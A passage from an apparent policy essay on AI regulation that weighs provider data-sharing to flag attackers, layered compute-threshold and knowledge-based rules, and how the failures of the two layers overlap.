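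Providers could share much less data and learn more from it. Suppose 100,000 customers, including 500 of the attackers, use a listed hacking tool, and providers exchange records only about them. The same system then flags 495 attackers and about 100 honest customers, so more than 80% of the flagged customers are attackers. Far fewer people lose any privacy, and investigators can question each flagged customer before anyone closes an account. The other 500 attackers, who used no listed tool, remain undetected.

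A schedule of dangerous combinations can be useful even when it misses many of them, because providers can use it to decide whose records to compare. Encryption could hide customers' identities until there is a match, as SecureDNA proposes for gene fragments. Neither measure helps if someone runs an open-weight model at home for the most revealing part of the work.

### Layered rules

No single draft handles all four cases, so a legislator might combine them. The simplest combination pairs a clear limit for routine duties with a backup clause based on knowledge. Companies above the compute or spending limit would have to test their models with likely tools, report the results and tell business customers what they had tested. Everyone else would have no routine duties, but could not knowingly supply or assemble a system for a serious attack. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines its schedules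 with a general ban in much the same way.

The two layers can carry different penalties. A company that miscounts its training compute might pay a fine, while someone who knowingly equips an attacker could go to prison. The numerical thresholds would give honest businesses certainty, but they would not be a defence for a person who built a dangerous system entirely from small models.

How much the second layer adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. If the limit misses 40% of dangerous combinations, the catch-all misses 70%, and the failures are independent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%. But if the catch-all misses everything that the limit misses, together they still miss 40%, so the catch-all adds nothing. For AI, the overlap in failures is probably somewhere between these extremes. In Case 2, the start-up is too small for the limit, but a vendor or an employee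 may learn what its client wants, so the catch-all may still apply. In Case 4, the models may be too small for the limit and the attacker may tell nobody, in which case both layers fail.

A third layer could narrow the remaining gap by giving assemblers a light duty before anyone knows of an attack. For example, a start-up could have to notify the regulator and carry out a standard test if it connects a listed component to a general-purpose model or runs a very large group of agents. Most small companies would never do either. The FRONTIER Act would probably let states try this. It would stop them from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but preserve their power to regulate the people who deploy and use AI.

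Officials and companies may also rely too much on any one layer. Officials with a broad notice power may neglect to update the limits, and a company that passes the routine tests may assume it has no further responsibility. The law could give companies some protection for following the published tests, as securities law does for offerings that meet fixed conditions. It would have to withdraw that protection from anyone who knew of a planned attack or arranged a system to stay just below the limits.
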